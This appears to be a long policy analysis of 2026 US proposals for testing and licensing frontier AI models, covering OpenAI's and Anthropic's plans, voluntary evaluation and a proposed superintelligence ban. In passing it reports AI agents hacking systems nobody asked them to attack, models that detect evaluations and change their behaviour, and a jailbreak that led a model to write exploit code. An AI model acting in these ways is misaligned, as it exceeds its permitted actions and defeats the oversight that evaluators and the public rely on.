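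This is a legal problem as well as a political one, because the First Amendment generally forbids prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before expressing something. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepted in the newsletter article that officials could probably regulate some aspects of a model's safety without affecting speech, but warned that "at some point you might" affect it. The White House's science office made the same argument in a post that NewsBusters quotes, saying that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

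The fear has some basis in recent events. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* described how a conservative campaign to pressure social networks had turned to AI companies. NetChoice complains that previous administrations also threatened technology companies over social media. So officials of both parties have reason to want influence over what these systems produce.

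An approval power could also distort competition. Lyons argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb compliance costs much more easily than a start-up can, which is one version of the regulatory capture charge. A rule that covered only frontier models would spare most small companies, but not any that built a frontier model.

A narrow rule would reduce the danger to speech too. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi defends restraint before release if it applies only to the leading developers' biggest models and follows formal procedures that are "difficult to abuse". Such a law could list the dangerous capabilities that justify refusing a release, set a deadline for the decision and let the developer appeal to a court. That would make it harder for officials to refuse a model because they disliked its politics, though a determined administration might still find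 a pretext.

The leverage also exists under voluntary testing. In May 2026, before Trump had signed any order, the White House reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, citing national security. Kahn notes that it did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5. Officials may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently, but no published rule required them to explain their decision.

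## The case for required evaluation as AI companies make it

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for compulsory evaluation. Either plan would replace case-by-case decisions, like the White House's reported limits on Mythos, with rules in a statute. The companies disagree about what should follow a bad result. OpenAI wants the government to test the most capable models before release but would let developers release them even if the results are bad. Anthropic wants an agency that can stop dangerous models, though its plan does not require outside testers to finish before a model is released to the public.

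In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, OpenAI argues for required evaluation partly on the grounds that the pace of AI should not be up to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". It adds that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match.

Anthropic puts more weight on the speed of AI progress. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its plan, says that models could barely write code a few years ago, whereas Mythos found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic supported the state laws that make developers describe their safety practices, but it no longer thinks disclosure is enough.

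### OpenAI's compulsory test

OpenAI wants Congress to use the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the starting point for federal rules. Developers would test their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire an independent auditor every year. The company calls this "reverse federalism", because the states write the rules first and Congress then adopts them.

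To these duties OpenAI would add a test by CAISI, in the following order.

1. Congress makes CAISI a permanent body with its own funding, hiring powers and access to classified computers. The test becomes compulsory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity.
2. Before public release, the developer of one of the most capable models submits it. The law sets thresholds for when a later version needs a new test.
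3. CAISI examines what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains.
4. CAISI may recommend changes but may not approve or block the release.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes CAISI's findings and its own response.

If CAISI misses a deadline in the statute, for lack of staff or hardware for example, the developer may release the model without penalty.

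Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the plan provision by provision in a markup also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan writes that the CAISI test is where "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory", and argues that in practice it would be a government red team attached to a disclosure requirement. Khan considers this workable for most risks but weakest against catastrophes.

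Khan also objects to the deadline rule, which would give developers automatic permission if CAISI missed its deadline, so the test would bind them least when CAISI was most overloaded. A draft House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget, but even then Khan expects CAISI to struggle to hire experts because the industry pays more. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could instead trigger a time-limited extension. A single extension of fixed length seems a sensible compromise, because it would give CAISI more time to finish without creating the open-ended reviews that opponents of approval rules fear.

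OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework is "in place". Khan warns that Congress could pass that clause in a day, while the evaluation methods might take years to develop. In the meantime, California's law, which is already in force, would be overridden before the federal test worked. OpenAI's plan makes such a gap more likely because it delays the compulsory test until CAISI is ready. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until the compulsory tests begin.

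Some of the blueprint's terms are also hard to enforce. Several duties depend on "severe risk", which it never defines. Khan compares the blueprint's "critical safety incident" to the reportable incident in a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks, a term that still had no settled definition four years later.

### Anthropic's evaluators and its options for blocking

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) came out eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic staff later turned the framework into legislative text at the request of some congressional offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

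The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models, but the financial condition excludes smaller companies. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

Covered developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. When they released a model that was materially more capable or less well guarded than its predecessors, they would publish a system card describing the model's abilities, the tests and the results. They would also publish a report on their overall risk every six months and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15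 days.

Each developer would regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, starting six months after the law is enacted. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review that includes any disagreement with the developer's risk estimate. The developer could keep confidential information out of the review but not suppress criticism of its conduct.

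Khan's objection to OpenAI's yearly audit, that the company hires and pays its own auditor, could also apply here. Anthropic anticipates part of it. To prevent "evaluator shopping", it suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them. But a legislator could adopt the rest of the framework without these suggestions. Khan wants Congress to consider a simpler arrangement in which the government does the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Anthropic also describes government evaluation as the ideal, but would rely on private evaluators first.

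Anthropic is less definite about blocking, and offers legislators a range of options. Under the main one, an agency would read the system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews and look for four violations:

- the developer did not complete or publish a required document;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

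The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on access to a model already in use.

Anthropic lists several ways to restrain the agency. Legislators could make it go to court for each remedy and forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. They could also require equal treatment of equally capable models and give developers a fast appeal. These limits would largely address the fear that officials might use approval to punish a company for its model's politics. But they would also reduce safety. An agency under these limits could not act on a danger that the NSA had found in a classified test if the developer and its evaluator had both missed it.

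### The two plans side by side

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public release of one of the most capable models; no numerical threshold | Training above 10²⁵ operations, by a developer with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
| Evaluator | CAISI before release; certified assessors periodically; an independent auditor yearly | The developer, plus at least one independent evaluator; possibly a government agency later |
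| Publication | Safety framework, transparency reports, CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Safety framework, system cards, risk reports every six months and the evaluator's review |
| Deadline | Statutory limit of unstated length; the developer may release if CAISI misses it | No deadline for outside review of a new model |
| Power to block | None | Several options, including bans on further models and limits on models in use |
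| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and with global revenue, with no amounts |
| Preemption | Yes, for state laws on the same frontier risks | Only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and then narrowly |

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can break into well-defended company networks without help. The model's safeguards stop most misuse, but testers sometimes get around them. The developer spends $3 billion a year on research and wants to release the model next Monday.

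Under OpenAI's plan, the developer should already have sent the model to CAISI. If it has not, a release on Monday would be illegal, and Congress would have to set the size of the penalty. If CAISI has the model and finishes evaluating it by its Friday deadline, it might recommend releasing the model first to the operators of power grids and hospitals. The developer could decline, release the model to everyone on Monday, and publish CAISI's warning with its own reasons. Federal agencies could probably use the model too, despite the bad result, because OpenAI would bar them only from systems that have not undergone a recognised evaluation. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer could release the model without having to respond to any finding.

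Under Anthropic's plan, the developer could also release the model on Monday, as long as it published a system card with the results of its cyber tests. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which might be months old, and the developer does not have to wait for a new one before the release. It also does not have to warn the agency beforehand. The developer would face legal consequences mainly after the release. If it admitted in its own assessment that there was a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, the agency could seek a fine or, in an extreme case, limits on access. If the developer judged the risk acceptable, the agency might have to wait for the evaluator to disagree before acting.

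So the government would probably find out earlier under OpenAI's plan, but Anthropic's plan would let it do more in response. Limiting access after release can work if the model runs on the developer's own servers. It would be close to useless if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because other people would already have copies.

### Amodei's five principles

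In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought President Trump's order should have made testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he also wanted companies to slow down. His reasons, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed having evaluators work inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

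Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) quote its main provisions.

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
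2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a commercial release, and also training or internal use, through a "well-defined administrative process".
3. Every frontier company gives evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether its safety practices work as it describes them.
4. A company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models until a waiting period has passed. The period might be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
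5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Under the November outline, the agency or a licensed tester would have to examine the model in the example above, and the government could stop Monday's release. This makes the outline considerably stricter than Anthropic's June framework. It also covers models that a company uses internally but has not released, which neither June plan would let the government block. The waiting period applies to research on new models and would not by itself delay a release to customers.

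The outline leaves hard questions for the law's drafters, such as how much more capable a model must be before the waiting period applies. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls about blocking models while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports the power to block them because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own products.

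Lifland also estimates, using his group's model, that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He describes the assumptions as generous because they apply the wait to every small improvement in an AI model. The figures are medians of very wide distributions, so they suggest only that the wait would delay automation by months rather than years.

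Amodei kept to Anthropic's June position on preemption and liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting a federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that comply with it would still be liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care.

### What Anthropic does voluntarily

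Anthropic has adopted parts of this programme without waiting for Congress. After the September essay, it began working with embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei announced the company would wait 14 days after training each model before using it for research on improving later ones. The company also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

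Lifland's model suggests that the 14-day wait would matter more than the postponed training. If Anthropic maintained the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks. Postponing the training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both steps are small compared with the slowdown Amodei calls for by law, as one would expect from a company whose competitors have not agreed to do the same.

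These steps add to Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which already provides for risk reports and external review. The policy's changelog lists five versions dated between February and July 2026, which shows how easily Anthropic can change its own obligations.

Embedded evaluators have a similar limitation. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the critic David Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can report a problem but cannot fine the company for it. Karpf's objection is strong against relying on Anthropic's voluntary version, but much weaker against the November outline, which would back the evaluators with a government power to block.

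### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Leaders of other AI companies have backed restraint in more general terms. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours one Saturday in September, four leading developers that "rarely agree on anything" endorsed a slower pace. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day at the end of November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds Microsoft's leaders to the group.

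A chief executive could endorse a slower pace and still object to a government veto or to a CAISI test before each release. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei's September call less than four months after lobbying President Trump against even a voluntary review. He may have changed his mind over the summer, or he may see a general slowdown as different from a government review. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also lobbied against the proposed review, though Meta later signed the voluntary White House accord.

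### The regulatory capture charge

AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, who still advises the president, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. He had made a broader accusation in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had renewed calls for reform, was "orchestrated". CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying the concern was "becoming a panic".

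Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the companies may just want to "cement their market position and block new competitors". Some people on the left who want regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is necessary, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

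The charge that the companies want to load costs onto start-ups fits Anthropic's framework badly, because the framework exempts every developer below its financial thresholds. Anthropic and its largest rivals would pay. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget, or 4 per cent of $500 million in revenue, a burden that a company of that size could afford. A stronger objection is that the thresholds could exempt developers of dangerous models. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt even if its model were as good at hacking as Mythos. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may become necessary, because the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

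OpenAI's blueprint is harder to judge because it gives no threshold. The company writes that the rules it proposes should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan replies that the blueprint asserts this protection but doesn't show how the rules would provide it. The audit and the CAISI test could still work as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier, depending on where the threshold is set and who pays. The proposed ban on unevaluated models in federal agencies could add to the problem. If CAISI were too busy to test a newcomer's model, the newcomer could still release it to the public, but might lose its government customers to an established company whose model CAISI had already tested.

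The charge is more persuasive when it is about who writes the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with frontier developers on methods for measuring AI's progress at improving itself, and to rely partly on measurements the developers supply. Khan argues that a neutral law resting on "industry-authored benchmarks" would in effect be an industry regime, and considers writing the benchmarks the companies' most lasting source of influence. The developers have much of the expertise, so excluding them would probably make the tests worse. Khan would let them contribute but require CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

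Sacks has also claimed that the companies want government approval to replace product liability, but under Anthropic's framework, complying with federal rules would not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. The company would also remain subject to state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong. One would not expect a company seeking protection from regulation to propose this. OpenAI rules out only "blanket" safe harbours, which leaves room for partial ones, and it asks for preemption. The charge of regulatory capture therefore has more support in OpenAI's plan than in Anthropic's.

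The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) also includes the accusation that the companies want antitrust law "suspended so you can form a cartel". Amodei did write in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that developers can collaborate on safety. Sharing test methods or incident reports would do little harm to competition. An agreement among the largest companies on how fast to improve their products is much more serious because it could protect whoever is ahead. An independent agency that set the pace in public would reduce that danger, though companies would still lobby it.

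In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) discusses Sacks's simplest question, which is why companies that want to slow down need Washington's permission. Stanton reports Amodei's answer that a single company acting unsafely could endanger the public even if most of the others behaved safely. That is a good reason for a law that binds every company, but each company should still do what it can alone, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. These mixed motives give Congress good reason to check the details of both plans, and in particular to decide for itself where the thresholds fall and who writes the tests.

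## How safety advocates judge voluntary testing

Most safety advocates want someone outside the AI companies to test frontier models before release, but they disagree about whether voluntary testing helps achieve that. Some welcome it because it gives the government skills and tools it will need for a later law. Others think it takes the place of a law. A third group, which includes Senator Bernie Sanders, thinks testing cannot make it safe to keep building more powerful systems and wants to ban superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities in all areas.

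Many advocates welcome voluntary testing and call it inadequate in the same statement. One example is Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), he calls the June 2026 order "an important step in the right direction" and then asks for a mandatory review.

### Voluntary testing as a foundation

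On May 11, 2026, six days after CAISI signed its latest testing agreements, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to President Trump to praise his reported plan to screen frontier models. The group took the agreements as a sign that the industry itself no longer thought "developer discretion alone" was enough.

Its letter describes how the government could build on voluntary tests. CAISI would develop standard evaluation methods, benchmarks and reporting formats. Federal contracts would then go only to developers that had completed the evaluation and received a "greenlight for release". Early tests matter for this condition because a test has to be designed before an agency can require companies to pass it. Developers would also have to report on cyber and weapons risks under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, and Congress would eventually create an office in the Commerce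 Department that could impose civil penalties.

The scheme would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Anthropic's framework would exempt a developer with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget. The scheme could cover that developer if it spent $100 million of its budget on computing for frontier training.

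The June order added a government benchmark for hacking ability, which Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls the "scaffolding" of a workable mandatory regime. Compulsory approval looks impractical for many dangers because experts dispute how to measure them. Hacking is easier to test because evaluators can check whether a software flaw exists and whether the model exploits it. The NSA could therefore use the same benchmark under a voluntary or compulsory scheme.

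This is right about individual tests but less convincing about the threshold, because officials must still decide how many flaws a model has to exploit, and how well defended the network has to be, before the model counts as dangerous. In *Rapid Reaction* (2026), a collection of staff comments from the Institute for Security and Technology, Jennifer Tang also warns that benchmarks may miss behaviour that emerges only when a model interacts with outside systems and tools.

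Tang's colleague Gabrielle Tran sees a further benefit in working relationships. Developers that take part in federal review learn how the government works, and each can accept scrutiny knowing that others share the burden. Tran thinks a government can coordinate rival companies in a way that an industry body cannot, but leaves open whether these benefits will appear.

The main objection is that a later administration can remove the basis for voluntary testing. Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, complained that since 2023 presidents had made and revoked rules for frontier models several times "by the stroke of a pen". CAISI's independence has also come into question since advocates praised it, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November.

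Secrecy also limits how much Congress can learn from the tests. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to publish the voluntary framework, partly so that legislators could use it when writing a law. The signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours compulsory testing, as well as the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. The groups also warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

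To address part of this problem, the May letter had suggested classified reports to Congress, yearly public reports and audits by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The order adopted little of this. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that it requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives the accountability office no role. Government testers are still gaining experience, but if they leave or a president closes the programme, little of what they learned will be on the public record for legislators to use.

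### Repairing the June order

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the order voluntary but add outside assessors and published criteria for trusted partners. It would model the assessors' role on FedRAMP, the federal government's programme for approving cloud services, in which an independent assessor examines a product and government officials decide whether to authorise it.

The Federation of American Scientists' plan would have the Defense Department choose the assessors from federally funded research centres, including ones run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. An extra assessor adds expense and delay, but the federation replies that the centres already have the contracts, facilities and staff they need. These would shorten the preparations, though the assessments would still take time. If the centres checked the benchmark once and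 reviewed it occasionally, the delay would be small. A second assessment of every model could delay each developer, which might make some less willing to volunteer.

Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects to the NSA's role itself. Hickok accepts that there is a security reason for classifying the benchmark, but would have preferred a public evaluation standard that built on CAISI's work. One reason is trade, since few foreign governments will trust an American intelligence agency to certify the AI systems they use. Fatima Faisal Khan writes in IST's collection that close intelligence allies are building their own evaluation frameworks, often more rigorous than the order's, yet the order contains no mechanism for sharing vulnerability information with them.

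### Voluntary testing as a substitute for law

Better assessors would not help if a company refused to submit its model. Just Security's essay argues that a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". That developer might be reckless or under the control of a foreign adversary, or it might cooperate today and change its mind next year.

Aguirre therefore wants the government to review the most powerful systems before release and block any that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that educates the public about advanced AI, asked Congress to put the June order into law and make the review mandatory. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily" (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*).

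Critics also object that the companies can shape the terms. The best evidence is the May draft of the order, which disclaimed any mandatory authority and, as Frazier and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein put it, "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". Frazier had proposed a voluntary scheme himself that month, so the objection does not come only from opponents of voluntary testing. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) had already criticised the plan for a working group made up only of government and industry representatives. The research institute feared that the group would formalise collaboration with "the very companies being evaluated" and leave out independent researchers, labour and consumer groups.

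A third complaint is that companies can gain credibility from government testing whatever the results. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports critics' warning that the order offers "performative reassurances" and changes little about how and when companies release models. These critics are worried by one of the advantages Tran lists, that review would distinguish participating companies from others. A company can truthfully tell customers that the government tested its model, but customers cannot find out whether the test went badly because CAISI no longer publishes its reports.

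Public Citizen thinks events have already shown that voluntary safety measures don't work. In *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, its AI policy director, J.B. Branch, responds to an incident in which a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the news, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX and dozens of other companies formed a voluntary safety alliance. Branch wants Congress to require safety tests, independent audits and incident reports, and to let regulators remove dangerous systems. The September accord, under which companies hire the auditors, drew similar criticism. A headline on the progressive news site Common Dreams called it "self-policing" (*'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*, 2026).

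The hack is strong evidence that voluntary measures did not prevent a serious failure, but it doesn't show that a compulsory test before release would have prevented it. Americans for Responsible Innovation had cited an earlier incident, in which outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos, to argue that checks before release are "necessary but insufficient". It asked for incident reporting for both released and unreleased models. Data & Society also wants monitoring after release, which a CAISI report it cites calls crucial. Branch's list covers this gap better than a compulsory test alone would.

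Defenders of voluntary testing can answer that it already reaches the companies that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others accepted the new framework at the White House in August, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). On the right, the America First Policy Institute, which supports the president's agenda, praised the order for letting security agencies test models "in a voluntary and timely manner" (Mahmood, *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, 2026). Without a federal law, rejecting these tests would leave the government knowing less about the models. But few critics want to stop the tests, and Aguirre wants to extend them, so this objection doesn't apply to most of them. The August agreement is also weak evidence of what the companies would do if a test threatened a profitable release.

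Compulsory review risks political abuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that an agency's reviewers should recuse themselves when the agency is in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action with the developer. Such a rule could soon matter for Anthropic. Hickok quotes a post by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying that his department had "kicked" the company "out of our building—forever". If that quarrel counted as a contract dispute, the rule might keep the NSA, which is part of the same department, from judging Anthropic's models. The independent assessors that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would then be more useful, though they also depend on the Defense Department.

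### Karpf's case against company-made limits

Dave Karpf thinks Dario Amodei is sincere about the dangers of AI but should not shape the rules. Karpf thinks Amodei wants the government to require everyone to adopt the tests and audits that Anthropic already has, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors.

Karpf's most specific objection is about money. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an outside evaluator worked in its offices and analysed the same data for $80,000, Karpf expects that person would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and so would have a reason not to offend the company. Matching the salaries would create a different problem if the money came from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR, Amodei's example of an embedded evaluator, has too few staff and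 that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He blames the absence of government enforcement. But American securities law already required Enron to have an independent audit, so the comparison also shows that a legal mandate is not enough. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from Enron. A compulsory AI audit could fail in the same way unless the law also dealt with who pays the evaluators and when they may take jobs at the companies they evaluate.

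The usual reply to Karpf is that AI developers have expertise that regulators lack. That justifies asking developers for evidence, but not letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. A rule can also both benefit Anthropic and reduce risk, so the fact that Anthropic proposed it is not enough reason for legislators to reject it. Karpf would rather start with existing powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could do more to hold AI companies liable for harm. That would avoid waiting for Congress, but companies are usually held liable after the harm has happened, whereas tests can be done beforehand.

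### Banning superintelligence and pausing development

Sanders said in June that the president's order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". On September 23, he and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

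A bill proposed by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar would ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before developing a model and need the department's approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

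On September 3, the day the two sponsors announced their plan, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have NIST publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. Casar told reporters that letting companies make commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other ...".

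Supporters of the ban object to the direction of AI development, which testing one model cannot change. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Parts of the safety movement earlier backed evaluation groups such as METR, hoping that companies would promise to slow down if a test revealed a dangerous ability. The bill would pause development without waiting for such a result.

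Even so, enforcing the bill would require a lot of testing. It bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Test results could decide whether a model is legal, which would give developers a strong reason to make models look harmless in tests. The deception trait is also so broad that a strict regulator might apply it to some current models, which already detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

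Testing has an even larger role in the slowdown favoured by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that outside assessors estimate how much risk each company creates and that the government set a maximum, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A year at that limit would bring the total risk to about 11 per cent, so a real limit would presumably have to be far lower. Current evaluations can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot reliably distinguish a monthly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. The group concedes that the policy needs more preparation and may be hard to carry out competently.

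The Alliance for Secure AI, which had asked for compulsory review in June, did not endorse the ban. Steinhauser said the sponsors deserved credit for taking the issue seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". The most common objection to the ban is that China would continue while American companies paused, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. Sanders replies that the United States and China could negotiate a treaty on AI, as Ronald Reagan did with the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons. The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek such agreements.

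The nuclear comparison shows that hostile governments can agree on limits, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can detect that an AI model is being trained. The bill's pause would also begin before any agreement with China existed. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a deal with China that covers "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspectors would need tests that both governments trust, so even an international ban would depend on much of the evaluation science that voluntary programmes are now developing.

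## The objection that voluntary testing has become licensing without law

Many safety advocates complain that a developer can refuse a voluntary test, but other critics think the leading American developers can no longer risk refusing. In June 2026 the government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit a release, although Congress had passed no law on testing or approving AI models.

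### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for use in cyber defence.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The department threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including UK AISI, which was still evaluating them.

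Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, but it did not accept that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

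Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found the jailbreak. They had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

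On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised officials earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. It also asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all frontier developers.

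### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 25 it became public that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

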